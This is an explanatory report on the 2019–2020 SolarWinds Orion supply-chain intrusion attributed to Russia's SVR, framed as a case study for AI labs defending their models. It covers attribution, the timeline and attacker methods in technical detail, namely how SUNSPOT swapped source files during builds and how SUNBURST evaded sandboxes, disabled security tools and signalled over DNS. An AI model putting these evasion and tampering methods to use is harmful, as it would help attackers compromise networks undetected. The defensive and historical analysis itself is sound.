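# The SolarWinds supply-chain intrusion into US government agencies, 2019–2020

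## What was Orion, and who attacked it?

The SolarWinds intrusion was a Russian espionage operation against the US government and private companies. It began in 2019 and came to light in December 2020. Hackers working for the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into SolarWinds, a software company in Austin, Texas, and hid a backdoor into customers' networks in updates to Orion, its network-monitoring program. Thousands of customers routinely installed the updates. The SVR spied for months on the few that interested it, including the US Departments of the Treasury, Homeland Security and Energy. Companies that train the most capable AI models also run a lot of software written by others, so the operation is a useful case for judging whether they could keep those models from a service like the SVR.

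### What Orion did

Orion is software that monitors the machines on an organisation's network, including staff computers, servers, and the routers and switches that carry traffic between them. A large network can have thousands of these. Orion lets IT administrators see in one place when a machine fails or slows down, and manage many of the devices from there. About 33,000 organisations used it in 2020. Federal agencies were heavy users, according to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a review of the government's response by the audit office of the US Congress.

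Orion runs "on premises", meaning that customers install it on their own machines, inside their own networks, instead of reaching it over the internet on servers that SolarWinds controls (Chesney, 2021, *SolarWinds and the Holiday Bear Campaign*). A corrupted copy of Orion therefore runs inside the customer's network, past the defences at the network's edge.

Orion also has extensive access to the network it monitors. To check on a server, a monitoring program has to connect to it and often log in. An Orion installation therefore contains a map of the network, working connections to much of it, and passwords for some of the systems on it. In an alert republished by CyNet CSIRT, a Cypriot computer-security team, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, noted that Orion typically uses "a significant number of highly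 privileged accounts". These accounts have administrator rights, so their holders can change settings, install software and in many cases read other people's files.

*ED 21-01*, CISA's emergency directive of 13 December 2020, told civilian agencies to disconnect the affected versions of Orion at once. Before bringing anything back, they were to assume that the attackers controlled every machine Orion had monitored, rebuild those machines from trusted copies, and reset every password or key that Orion used or stored. CISA made this worst-case assumption on the day the news broke. Three weeks later, it replaced the order with rules that separated networks where the backdoor had only sent its first signals from networks where the attackers had gone further. But the original assumption was a fair description of what attackers could do through Orion, even if the SVR did not do it everywhere.

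Security tools also tended to ignore Orion. It contacted machines all over a network at all hours, much as an intruder exploring the network would, so defenders who ran it had to learn to disregard that activity. According to German press reports in December 2020, SolarWinds had for some time encouraged customers to disable anti-malware tools before installing its products.

### Why customers trusted the update

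Software makers send out updates, new versions of a program that fix faults or add features. Programmers write the source code, which people can read, and a build server turns it into the finished program that customers run. Customers of a commercial product like Orion receive only the finished program, so they cannot easily compare it with the source code, and few would have the staff to try.

Customers can check the file's signature. In code signing, the maker computes a short fingerprint of the finished file and signs that fingerprint with a secret key. The customer's computer recomputes the fingerprint and uses a matching public key to check it against the signature. If anyone has altered the file after signing, even slightly, the check fails. A valid signature is therefore good evidence that the file came from the holder of the key and has not changed since signing, but it does not show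 whether anyone tampered with the program before it was signed.

The SVR inserted malicious code into Orion. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* (Solorigate was Microsoft's name for the malware) concludes that the code probably entered Orion before the last stages of the build, so SolarWinds signed it along with everything else. The signature made it easier for the file to carry out privileged actions without drawing attention.

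The thing they had hidden was a backdoor, which GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021) defines as a program that can give an intruder remote access to an infected computer. The security company FireEye named this one SUNBURST. (SUNSPOT, a similar name that is easy to confuse with it, is the separate tool that inserted SUNBURST into Orion on SolarWinds' build server.)

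In a supply-chain attack, the attacker breaks into a target through software, hardware or services that the target gets from someone else. This appeals to spies because one break-in at a supplier can give them access to thousands of customers, including some whose defences would have been hard to beat directly. But most of those customers are of no interest to the spies, and any of them might notice something odd and raise the alarm.

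CISA found evidence that the SVR also entered some networks by routes unrelated to Orion, so the usual name for the affair, "SolarWinds", describes only part of it. Chesney argues that the attention paid to SolarWinds has let other companies and agencies off lightly.

### The SVR and its names

The SVR is Russia's civilian foreign intelligence service and the successor to the KGB's First Chief Directorate, which ran Soviet spying abroad. It is separate from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, and the FSB, its domestic security service. According to the UK government's *Russia*, a press release on the service's hacking programme, the SVR mainly targets governments, diplomats, think tanks, healthcare and energy, and has used its access to government networks in Europe and NATO countries to collect intelligence since at least 2011. MITRE's *APT29* (2017), a still-updated entry in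 a public catalogue of hacking groups, dates the SVR group's activity back to at least 2008 and lists a reported break-in at the Democratic National Committee in 2015. The service had therefore been hacking for years before the SolarWinds intrusion, but the method was new to it.

The hackers have several names because security companies usually label a set of intrusions by its tools and habits before they know who is responsible, and each company has its own labels. FireEye called the people behind the Orion backdoor UNC2452, and another security company, Volexity, called them Dark Halo. StellarParticle and SolarStorm also appeared in industry reports. Microsoft called them Nobelium and later Midnight Blizzard. The older names for the SVR's hackers are APT29, Cozy Bear and the Dukes. In a profile of the group, Zettl-Schabath, Bund and colleagues match several of these labels to the companies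 that use them.

### How good is the attribution?

Within days, unnamed US officials were telling reporters that Russia was responsible, while President Trump suggested that it might have been China. At the end of December, Recorded Future (2020), a threat-intelligence company, described the public evidence against Russia as scant. The first formal statement came on 5 January 2021, when the investigating agencies called the attackers "likely Russian in origin" and the operation an effort to gather intelligence, in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021). They did not name a particular intelligence service.

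The companies doing much of the forensic work were even more cautious. None had definitively blamed Russia when The Record's *The SolarWinds Hack and the Perils of Attribution* surveyed them that week. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, said only that the attack was "very consistent" with the SVR. Joe Slowik, a researcher at DomainTools, told The Record that the intrusion looked different from what analysts associated with APT29, partly because they had seen so little of the group in recent years. SolarWinds had not independently verified the attackers' identity.

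Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, later found three similarities between SUNBURST and Kazuar, a tool used by a different hacking group, Turla. Carrier Management (2021) reported that the two programs used similar methods to hide their functions from analysts and to identify victims, and a similar formula to calculate how long to stay dormant. Kaspersky's head of research, Costin Raiu, thought that three such matches were "more than a coincidence", but the reason for them is less clear, because programmers can change employers and hackers can copy one another's code, sometimes on purpose to mislead. Analysts mostly tie Turla to the FSB, so the finding would have moved the blame from one Russian agency to another. DomainTools judged that simply equating SUNBURST with Turla was hard to reconcile with the many government and confidential sources pointing to the SVR. It also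 observed that little published evidence supported either link, Turla to the FSB or SUNBURST to the SVR.

On 15 April 2021, the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2021) formally named the SVR as the perpetrator and reported that the US intelligence community had "high confidence" in that judgement. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called the SVR's responsibility "highly likely" the same day in *UK and US call out Russia for SolarWinds compromise* (2021). The White House gave no evidence, which is normal when the evidence would expose an intelligence source, but outsiders therefore cannot see the basis for the stated confidence.

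There is some reason to think the confidence grade was meaningful. In the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021), held that morning, officials also discussed reports that Russian officers had encouraged Taliban attacks on US troops. They claimed only "low to moderate" confidence in those reports, citing their reliance on detainees' statements and the difficulty of working in Afghanistan. If the administration had wanted to make every possible accusation against Moscow, it could have claimed more confidence.

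Better support came later from a private company, Mandiant, the successor to FireEye, which compared its observations of UNC2452 with its detailed records of APT29 and concluded that they were the same group. Security Solutions Media reported that the assessment rested on Mandiant's own first-hand data, and a May 2022 note on FireEye's original public disclosure, *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020), records the merger of the two labels. This largely answers Slowik's doubt about the unfamiliar behaviour. It does not by itself show that APT29 belongs to the SVR, a link that still depends mainly on governments. Unusually concrete public support for that link came from press reports in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had connected the hackers to the SVR by getting into the security cameras at the group's office.

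Russia denies any involvement. On 18 May 2021 the SVR's director, Sergei Naryshkin, told the BBC that the claims were "like a bad detective novel", according to RFE/RL's *SVR Chief Denies Russia Was Behind Solarwinds Cyberattack*. He added that he would be flattered if his service had managed such an attack, but could not take the credit. A spy chief would deny the attack whether or not his service did it, so his denial is little evidence either way. The government assessments and Mandiant's comparison make it very likely that the SVR was responsible, though the public cannot check all the evidence.

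Neither government accused the SVR of sabotage. The January statement described the operation as intelligence gathering, and the White House was still calling it cyber espionage in April. On the April call, a reporter asked why espionage deserved a public response at all, given that the United States and its allies do the same. The officials pointed to the breadth of the compromise and the cost of the clean-up, which fell mostly on private companies. They also argued that an intruder with this kind of access could go from spying on a network to disrupting it faster than any defender could react.

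### Chronology

The start date of the intrusion is less certain than the later dates. SolarWinds' *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* (January 2021) traced the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019, and Krebs on Security (2021) gives 4 September as the day the attackers compromised the company's development environment. GAO also used September in its 2021 account, but by January 2022 it had moved the start back to "as early as January 2019", citing SolarWinds' chief executive. The later account is more reliable because the company had had more time to search its records.

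- January 2019: the earliest date given for the attackers' entry into SolarWinds' network.
- 4 September 2019: the attackers reach the development environment, by the company's first timeline.
- October 2019: SolarWinds releases a version of Orion that contains the attackers' test code.
- 20 February 2020: the attackers begin inserting SUNBURST into Orion.
- March 2020: SolarWinds starts sending customers the signed updates with the backdoor inside.
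- June 2020: the attackers remove their malicious code from SolarWinds' systems.
- 8 December 2020: FireEye announces that hackers have broken into its network and stolen its security-testing tools.
- 13 December 2020: FireEye discloses the Orion backdoor to the public, a day after SolarWinds learned of it.

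## How did a backdoor get into a signed update?

The SVR's hackers spent about nine months inside SolarWinds before they altered anything that customers would receive. *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, which SolarWinds published in May 2021, reports that the attackers used working logins to study the company's software development environment, internal systems and Microsoft 365 accounts for at least nine months before October 2019. They had therefore arrived by January 2019. *Hackers targeted SolarWinds earlier than previously known* (Tucker, 2021), an Associated Press report, quotes the company's chief executive, Sudhakar Ramakrishna, describing what they did that January as "very early recon activities".

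The attackers also created and moved files that SolarWinds believes contained source code for Orion and other products, although it could not recover the contents. They read some employees' email and may also have copied data from the customer portal, which held customers' names, email addresses, encrypted login details and the hardware addresses of registered Orion servers. The source code was probably the most useful thing they took. The malware they later put on the build server identified a particular Orion file by its exact contents, and the backdoor closely imitated the style of Orion's own programmers. Both would have been hard to write without a copy of the source code.

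### A test with nothing in it

The attackers rehearsed before they sent anything harmful. ReversingLabs, a company that inspects software for tampering, found that someone had added an empty class (a named container for code) to an Orion library that SolarWinds compiled on 10 October 2019. A library is a file of code that a larger program loads when it runs. The empty class did nothing on customers' machines, but five months later the attackers filled it with the backdoor.

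The empty class tested whether a change made by the attackers could get through compiling, signing and release without anyone at SolarWinds objecting. Krebs on Security reported that the October update carried the test code to customers. The attackers kept making trial insertions through November, according to TechTarget's *SolarWinds confirms supply chain attack began in 2019*. The risk was small, since a programmer who noticed an empty class would more likely have taken it for a colleague's unfinished work than for an intrusion. Its name, OrionImprovementBusinessLayer, also resembled one that SolarWinds already used elsewhere in Orion.

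### SUNSPOT, step by step

SUNSPOT, the program that put the real backdoor into Orion, has an internal timestamp of 20 February 2020. Attackers can fake such timestamps, but this one fits the rest of the timeline. In its January 2021 account, SolarWinds called the February tool "an updated version", so an earlier version probably made the October change.

CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by one of the security companies that SolarWinds brought in to investigate, describes how the tool worked. The attackers installed it on a build server under the name taskhostsvc.exe, which resembles the name of a genuine Windows program, and set it to start whenever the machine did. It then ran in the background and did the following:

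1. Every second, SUNSPOT looked through the programs running on the server for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that manages the compiling of source code. It had to check this often because it needed to change the source code before the compiler read it.
2. When it found MsBuild.exe, it read that program's memory to see which project the server was building. It went ahead only if the project was Orion.
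3. It computed a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, for a source file called InventoryManager.cs and compared it with the value the attackers expected. It also decrypted its own malicious version of the file and checked the hash of that. If either check failed, it left the original alone.
4. It made a backup of the original file and put the malicious version in its place, under the same name.
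5. MsBuild.exe compiled the malicious file along with the rest of Orion. Compilers print warnings about code that looks doubtful, and developers may read them in the build log. The attackers had therefore placed instructions around their added lines that switched the warnings off and then on again.
6. SUNSPOT waited for MsBuild.exe to finish, restored the original file and deleted the backup.

Much of this effort went into avoiding a failed build, because a developer investigating the failure might have found the malware. The hash check in the third step served this purpose. If a SolarWinds programmer had edited InventoryManager.cs since the attackers copied it, the malicious version might no longer have fitted the code around it, and the build could have broken. In that case SUNSPOT would have done nothing, and the attackers would have missed a release but stayed undetected. The attackers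 could also signal SUNSPOT to quit, and it would first finish any swap in progress so that it did not leave a half-changed file behind.

The attackers also tried to keep security staff from noticing SUNSPOT. The program encrypted its error log and gave the file a name that suggested VMware, a maker of widely used server software. CrowdStrike noticed that the encryption key also appears in several popular video games. The attackers may have picked it because a virus scanner that searched for the key would also flag the games.

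The malicious file combined Orion's own code with the source code of the whole backdoor. The attackers added a few lines to an Orion routine that inventories the network in the background, and those lines started the backdoor as a separate task. If the backdoor failed to start, the added code discarded the error so that Orion would keep running normally. ReversingLabs judged the location well chosen because the routine already handled long-running background work. The attackers also gave their functions the same names as real Orion functions that did similar jobs. They compressed and encoded pieces of text that security tools often search for, such as a command that lists a computer's drivers. Scrambled text is less likely to trigger an automatic search, but it looks odd to any programmer who reads the file.

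### Release and removal

The first known Orion library containing the backdoor dates from 24 March 2020, the day SolarWinds signed it. FireEye later found it in a routine patch on the company's update site. ReversingLabs identified two more backdoored builds, which SolarWinds compiled on 21 April and 11 May. SolarWinds' chief executive confirmed in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* (2021), submitted to the Senate Intelligence Committee, that three versions of Orion contained the backdoor, all released between March and June 2020.

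SolarWinds stated in January 2021 that the attackers "removed the SUNBURST malicious code from our environment in June 2020". Ramakrishna's testimony is consistent with this, since it describes the releases after June as clean. The company gave no motive. A plausible one is that the attackers had already reached the networks they wanted, so each further build risked discovery for little gain. Removing the code from SolarWinds did not remove it from the systems of customers who had already installed it, and FireEye still described the campaign as ongoing in December 2020. The attackers also left some traces of their work, including a copy of SUNSPOT that CrowdStrike later identified on disk.

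### Why the signature was valid and the source looked clean

Because the attackers changed Orion before SolarWinds signed it, they did not need to forge the signature or steal the signing key. ReversingLabs found that SolarWinds had signed the first backdoored library within a minute of compiling it. The signing time is reliable because a server outside SolarWinds' build environment confirmed it. The signature correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and had not changed since it was signed. A customer who compared its copy with another customer's would have found no difference, because SolarWinds sent both the same file.

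Code review would also have missed the backdoor. Reviewers check changes in the repository, a central store that records every change to the source code, and according to SolarWinds, the attackers never modified it. The malicious InventoryManager.cs existed under that name only on the build server, and only while a build was running. Before and after each build, the file was the genuine version.

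SolarWinds had an interest in saying that its repository was intact, so the claim needs some independent support. ReversingLabs, which worked from the shipped files before anyone had published details of SUNSPOT, could not tell whether the attackers had changed the stored source or only the copy on the build machine. It concluded that they must have changed source code at some point, because it judged a minute too short for an intruder to replace the finished library and make all the timestamps agree. SUNSPOT removes most of the remaining doubt, because if the attackers had already planted their code in the repository, every build would have included it automatically, and they would have had no reason to write a tool that swapped a file in and out each time.

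Neither check covered the step between the reviewed source and the signed program. Ramakrishna told the Senate that code signing had "proven to be inadequate" on its own, and SolarWinds began to compare its finished programs with their source code. ReversingLabs argued that comparing each new release with the last would also have raised alarms, because a mature network-monitoring library had suddenly gained the ability to list running programs, change account privileges and restart the computer. The argument is fair, though ReversingLabs sells tools for this kind of inspection and already knew which file to look at.

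### How did the attackers first get in?

SolarWinds has never established how the attackers first gained access. In its May 2021 update, it conceded that it did not know "precisely when or how" this happened and offered three likely explanations. The attackers might have used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the product's maker, in another company's software or device. They might have guessed a password, for instance by trying a few common ones against many accounts. Or they might have tricked an employee, perhaps with a phishing email. The company ruled out a known flaw that it had failed to patch, but it did not present the three explanations as a complete list.

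The *Amended Complaint* (2024) is more specific. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, filed it in a fraud case against SolarWinds that the agency later dropped. The SEC alleged that in January 2019 the attackers entered through the company's virtual private network (VPN), the encrypted connection that lets staff work from outside the office, using a device that SolarWinds did not manage and an account with administrator rights. The SEC called this the earliest confirmed access but allowed that the attackers might have got in earlier by some other means.

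These two versions are compatible. The SEC's version identifies the route, but a VPN login requires an account and usually a password, and the attackers could have obtained these in any of the three ways SolarWinds suggested. The investigation began almost two years after that login, and many of the records that could have settled the matter were probably gone by then.

#### The "solarwinds123" password

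After the discovery, the press circulated a much simpler explanation. According to ITPro's *SolarWinds blames intern for weak ‘solarwinds123’ password*, security researcher Vinoth Kumar had found the password "solarwinds123" exposed in 2019 and told Reuters that it gave access to the company's update server. Members of Congress asked about the password at a joint hearing in February 2021, and the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Oversight and Homeland Security Committees Discussed Next Steps* (2021) records the answers. Kevin Thompson, the former chief executive, blamed an intern who had broken the company's password rules. Ramakrishna believed the intern had used the password on a server in 2017, and said the security team removed it immediately after receiving a report.

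If the intern set the password in 2017 and Kumar was the first to report it, it may have been exposed for up to two years. But the hearing did not make clear whether the attackers had used the password, according to a commentary on the website of Tufts University's Fletcher School.

Even if the attackers had used the update server's password, that would not explain much. Someone who logged in might have been able to replace files there, but the replacements would have lacked a valid SolarWinds signature. The backdoored files had one because they came out of SolarWinds' own build process, which the attackers had reached by some other path. The password is evidence of careless habits, and it could still have mattered if staff had used it, or something like it, on other systems, but no public evidence shows that they did.

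#### JetBrains and TeamCity

The other theory was that SolarWinds had itself been the victim of a supply-chain attack. SolarWinds used TeamCity, a program for automatically building and testing software, made by the Czech-based company JetBrains. On 6 January 2021 Reuters reported, in a story carried by Claims Journal (2021), that the FBI was investigating whether the hackers had broken into TeamCity to breach JetBrains' customers. It cited two unnamed people familiar with the investigation. The New York Times ran a similar story. As Infosecurity Magazine summarised it, investigators did not know whether the hackers had used TeamCity to get into SolarWinds, to attack US government systems directly, or not at all. Neither report presented a compromise of TeamCity as established.

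JetBrains denied any part in the attack the same day. In *Statement on the story from The New York Times regarding JetBrains*, its chief executive, Shafirov (2021), wrote that no government agency had contacted the company and that it did not know of any investigation. He added that if the attackers had somehow used TeamCity, the cause could have been how a customer had set it up rather than a flaw in the product. A day later, JetBrains' *An Update on SolarWinds* (2021) quoted a SolarWinds spokesman telling the Wall Street Journal that SolarWinds had seen no evidence linking the incident to a compromise of TeamCity.

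JetBrains's denial is weak evidence by itself. The company said it had heard nothing from SolarWinds or the authorities, so it knew little beyond what newspapers had reported. The SolarWinds statement is better evidence, though SolarWinds was still reviewing its tools at the time.

CrowdStrike's analysis, published a few days later, weakened the theory further. SUNSPOT ran as a separate program on the build server and watched for Microsoft's build tool, so it did not need a flaw in TeamCity to work. This does not show how the attackers reached the build server. When SolarWinds listed its likely explanations in May, it included an unknown flaw in another company's product but did not name the product. So a compromise of TeamCity remains possible, but no public evidence supports it, and the VPN login is a better-documented way in.

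### How well did SolarWinds protect itself?

If the SEC was right about the VPN, a SolarWinds network engineer had warned the company about the weakness the attackers used. In June 2018, seven months before the earliest confirmed access, he pointed out that people could connect to the VPN from devices the company did not control. He later explained that an intruder who did so "can basically do whatever without us detecting it until it's too late". The SEC's *SolarWinds Corporation and Timothy G. Brown*, a summary of the case, alleges that the engineer's presentation reached Brown, the company's head of security, among others.

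The SEC quoted many other internal messages. A 2017 presentation described an "unnecessary level of risk" because too many accounts had administrator rights. In October 2018, the month SolarWinds went public, Brown wrote that the company's security left it "in a very vulnerable state for our critical assets". In August 2019, while the attackers were inside, he warned that access to critical systems and data was "inappropriate". That same year, the company's chief information officer listed the small size of its security incident team as a key risk.

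SolarWinds told customers on its website that it built its products under a "secure development lifecycle", a set of practices for designing and testing secure software. A January 2018 email to senior managers admitted that the company did not do some of what this statement described. The practices also did not cover the server behind the Orion Improvement Program, a part of Orion that communicates with SolarWinds. When an employee asked in June 2020 whether they did, the attackers had already disguised SUNBURST's messages as that program's traffic.

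The SEC chose these quotations to make its case in a lawsuit. Engineers at most large companies write worried emails about security, and a regulator could probably assemble an unflattering selection from them. The messages also vary in their relevance to the attack. A better development lifecycle would have reduced faults in Orion's code, but SUNSPOT did not rely on such faults and acted after the code review stage. The loose control of administrator accounts and remote access is more relevant, because the attackers are said to have come in through one of those accounts and then moved around for months.

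Ramakrishna told the Senate that, in the view of outside experts, any company would struggle to defend itself against a state using its full resources, and that the same methods could work against other software makers. This argument served SolarWinds' interests, but it has some merit. The company described its build process as common throughout the industry, and signing a program straight after compiling it is normal practice.

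The two accounts mostly cover different stages of the operation. Getting into SolarWinds may have been fairly easy, but getting a backdoor through its build process without breaking any builds took skill and a lot of preparation. If SolarWinds had closed the VPN gap in 2018, the SVR was patient enough that it might well have found another way in. But with fewer administrator accounts and closer monitoring, the attackers would have had a harder time staying unnoticed for the nine months they spent learning how the company built Orion.

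## What did the backdoor do on a customer's network?

On most networks, SUNBURST waited, checked where it was running, sent the attackers the network's name and shut down when they were not interested. On a few, it opened a channel through which the attackers could run commands and install other malware.

After a customer installed the update, Orion's altered inventory routine started the backdoor, SUNBURST, at intervals. Each time, SUNBURST ran a series of checks before contacting its operators. If a check failed, SUNBURST stopped until the routine started it again.

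### The first checks

Eckels, Smith and Ballenthin (2020), in *SUNBURST Additional Technical Details*, reconstructed these checks from the backdoor's code. SUNBURST went ahead only if all of the following were true:

- It was running inside Orion's own process, solarwinds.businesslayerhost. An analyst who loaded the file into some other program would have seen nothing happen.
- Its file was at least 12 to 14 days old (it picked the exact threshold at random). Security companies often test suspicious files in a sandbox, an isolated computer that records what a program does, but they rarely watch one file for two weeks.
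- The attackers had not already ordered it to stop. It recorded such an order in one of Orion's settings files.
- The machine belonged to a Windows domain, a group of computers that an organisation manages together under an internal name. Most business servers do, but an analyst's test machine often does not.
- That internal name was not on a list of exclusions. The list covered names containing "test" or "solarwinds", and several others that probably belonged to SolarWinds' own networks.
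- The machine could look up the internet address of api.solarwinds.com, which showed that it had a working connection.

Pearce (2021) argues in *Malware Analysis Report for SolarWinds.Orion.Core.BusinessLayer.dll*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that many of these features were probably meant to hide the backdoor from SolarWinds' own developers. The developers ran new versions of Orion before any customer did, so they had the first chance to notice the backdoor's activity. The connection check also stopped SUNBURST from trying to contact the attackers on networks without internet access, where failed attempts might have raised an alarm.

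The backdoor did not always wait two weeks after a customer installed it. Symantec's *Raindrop* documents a case in which an organisation installed the update in early July 2020 and the attackers put second-stage malware on one of its computers the next day. This is probably because SUNBURST counted the two weeks from the date its file was last written, and installers often keep the date from the original package. A customer who installed a two-month-old update may therefore have had no waiting period.

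### Avoiding security tools

SUNBURST next compared the programs, services and drivers running on the machine with a built-in list of security tools. The list stored each name as a hash, which is easy to compute from the name but very hard to reverse, so analysts who read the code saw only long numbers. Volunteers eventually recovered the whole list by hashing enormous numbers of candidate names until they found the ones that matched.

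SUNBURST's next step depended on which tools it found. If it found any of more than 100 listed programs, it stopped and tried again later. Most of these were tools for analyzing malware or recording network traffic, such as Wireshark. The list Pearce reproduces also includes ordinary antivirus products from Avast, AVG and Kaspersky, the monitoring product Tanium, and a program called solarwindsdiagnostics.

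SUNBURST tried to disable other security products. If it found Windows Defender or software from CrowdStrike, Carbon Black, FireEye, ESET or F-Secure, it changed a Windows setting so that the product would not start after the machine's next reboot. It recorded the change and from then on treated the product as disabled without checking, so it could run alongside a security product that was still working.

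Pearce considered it unusual for malware to stop when it detected a commercial monitoring product, and took this as a sign that the attackers hoped to keep the backdoor for a long time. This behavior also affects how to interpret Kaspersky's victim data. *Sunburst*, a post on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reported that about 100 Kaspersky customers had downloaded the tainted update and that none appeared to have interested the attackers enough to receive second-stage malware. But SUNBURST would not proceed while Kaspersky's antivirus was running, so many of those customers may never have come to the attackers' attention.

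### Signalling through DNS

If SUNBURST found no obstacle, it contacted the attackers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into numerical IP addresses. A computer sends the name to a DNS server, and if that server does not have the address, the lookup eventually reaches a name server controlled by the domain's owner. The attackers owned avsvmcloud.com, so they received the lookups for names ending in it. DomainTools found that they had acquired the domain in December 2019, probably after a previous owner let it expire, and that it resembled the name of a cloud-hosting service.

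SUNBURST hid its messages in the first part of the domain name it looked up. This part looked like random letters and digits, but it contained an identification number for the installation and a piece of the network's internal name. According to Symantec's *SolarWinds* series of technical posts, SUNBURST sent the internal name up to 14 characters at a time. It used later lookups to report which security products were running. The lookups went through the customer's normal DNS service, so at this stage the Orion server did not need to connect directly to the attackers' computers.

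The attackers replied with an IP address. SUNBURST checked which range the address fell into and treated that range as a command, without ever connecting to the address. The main commands were to keep waiting, to stop permanently, or to prepare to connect to a command-and-control server. A private-network address also made SUNBURST stop, probably because analysts' test systems often return such addresses as fake replies. Symantec found that the attackers had used ranges belonging to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which would not have looked strange in a log.

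#### One installation, from first lookup to shutdown

Someone posted the lookups from one customer's installation on SolarWinds' community forum. *Targeting Process for the SolarWinds Backdoor*, published by Netresec, which makes tools for analysing network traffic, decodes them. The attackers did not pursue this customer.

| Time (UTC), 2020 | What the lookup contained | Address in the reply | What SUNBURST did |
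|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July, 00:03 | The internal name "omeros.local" | 8.18.145.139 | Waited about an hour |
| 4 July, 01:08 | Carbon Black is running | 8.18.145.62 | Waited about a day |
| 5 July, 01:15 | Nothing new | 8.18.144.150 | Waited about a day |
| 6 July, 02:42 | Nothing new | 8.18.145.151 | Waited about a day |
| 7 July, 03:52 | Nothing new | 20.140.84.127 | Stopped for good |

The first four addresses are in a range that meant "keep waiting", and the last is in one that meant "stop". The final number of the address also set the delay. SUNBURST used only the binary digits of that number worth 64, 16 and 4. In the first reply, 139 is 128 + 8 + 2 + 1, which includes none of the three, and a total of zero meant a delay of between 30 minutes and two hours. In the second reply, 62 is 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2, which includes 16 and 4. Those add up to 20, the code for a delay of about a day.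 The three digits allowed eight delays, the longest about a month.

The stop order was meant to be permanent. SUNBURST recorded it in Orion's settings and, according to Symantec, tried to restore the settings of any security products it had disabled. But Pearce noticed that the backdoor could start contacting its server again if a later Orion patch overwrote the settings file.

#### What happened when the attackers were interested

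No complete public record exists of the same exchange with a chosen victim, so Netresec pieced together an illustration from partial data. It used Pima County, a local government in Arizona, whose network was called central.pima.gov. In the illustration, SUNBURST sends the network's name in two parts, "central.pima.g" and then "ov", and receives several orders to wait. It then gets the address 184.72.181.52, which means "prepare to connect". One to three minutes later it makes another lookup and receives the name of a server, deftsecurity.com.

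The timings of the earlier steps are invented, but the last step is well supported. Netresec matched a lookup from Pima County's network at about 22:30 on 11 June 2020 to a reply naming deftsecurity.com in a record FireEye published. SUNBURST accepted a server name only if the previous reply was the order to prepare, and otherwise treated the name as an error.

After the discovery in December 2020, FireEye, Microsoft and the domain registrar GoDaddy redirected avsvmcloud.com to a server that Microsoft controlled. They gave the server an address in one of the "stop" ranges, so any copy of SUNBURST that was still making lookups shut itself down. This did not affect other malware that the attackers had already installed.

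### How the attackers chose their victims

Thousands of installations of the backdoor were contacting the attackers, and Kaspersky's researchers doubted that any hacking group could work through 18,000 networks by hand. The attackers could use DNS to sort the networks with little effort. They could see each network's internal name and security products, and possibly its public internet address. This was often enough to recognise a government department or a large company, but it was not always reliable.

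Netresec's *Twenty-three SUNBURST Targets Identified* includes a network that the attackers seem to have mistaken for Microsoft's. On 22 May 2020, an installation finished reporting that its network was called "WincoreWindows.local" and had no listed security products. By 26 May, the attackers had ordered it to prepare for a connection. Wincore makes windows and doors in West Virginia. About four weeks later, the attackers activated an installation on a network called "wctc.msft", which sounds much more like Microsoft. The earliest activation in Netresec's data, on 14 May, may have been a similar error, since the network was called "nsanet.local" but did not belong to the National Security Agency.

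Netresec's view that the attackers mistook Wincore for part of Microsoft is a guess, but it is hard to see why else Russian intelligence would have been interested in a window maker. The mistake suggests that they chose targets mainly by name, either by reading through a list or by searching it for keywords. They may have stolen customer records from SolarWinds, but if so, they do not seem to have checked Wincore's name against them.

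DNS lookups show that the attackers chose most of their targets between May and July 2020. Netresec's *Finding Targeted SUNBURST Victims with pDNS* lists 45 lookups from installations that the attackers had ordered to prepare. Of these, 42 are from those three months, and the last is from 29 September. This fits Microsoft's estimate, based on the release date and the backdoor's built-in delay, that the attackers spent about a month selecting victims and preparing tools, and began working inside networks by hand as early as May.

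### From 18,000 customers to fewer than 100

Security Affairs' *SolarWinds confirmes 18,000 customers may have been impacted* reported SolarWinds' first estimate that fewer than 18,000 of its roughly 33,000 Orion customers might be affected. According to SolarWinds, 18,000 was the number of customers that had downloaded an affected version, though press reports often gave it as the number of organisations hacked.

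Some of these customers never installed the download. Others installed it on servers with no internet access, where SUNBURST could not contact the attackers. SolarWinds believed that only a very small proportion of the customers whose servers were online had any contact with the attackers' command-and-control server. The company must have meant the server that the attackers used for chosen victims, because every working installation made DNS lookups. In an estimate that TechTarget dates to 7 May 2021, SolarWinds said that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 customers through SUNBURST.

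SolarWinds had good reason to want a low number, but outside evidence also suggests one. Netresec estimated that about 99.5% of installed backdoors never received the order to prepare. If all 18,000 customers had installed the update, with one backdoor each, the remaining 0.5% would be 90 backdoors. But the two estimates are not independent, because both rely on incomplete collections of DNS records. By late January 2021, Netresec had found the names of only 23 activated networks, and some organisations had more than one.

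The US government's figures are slightly higher. In January 2021, CISA and its partner agencies knew of fewer than ten federal agencies where the attackers had gone beyond the initial backdoor. The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki and Deputy National Security Advisor* (2021), from 17 February, put the total at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. Anne Neuberger, who led the response, warned that investigators might find more. She did not explain how the government counted victims. Its total may include some that the SVR reached without Orion, and SolarWinds did not count those.

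In April the White House said the SVR had gained the ability to spy on or disrupt "more than 16,000 computer systems", as quoted by The CyberWire. This number describes what the attackers could have done, so it does not conflict with the estimate of about 100 victims. The smaller number is the better guide to how much spying took place, but any of the thousands of online installations could have become a victim if the attackers had sent it a different reply.

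The DNS records are not enough to establish what happened on a particular network. An order to prepare shows that the attackers were interested, but not that they went on to steal anything. A stop order does not show that they left the victim alone. Eckels and colleagues warned that the attackers could have done their work before switching SUNBURST off.

### Web traffic that looked like Orion's

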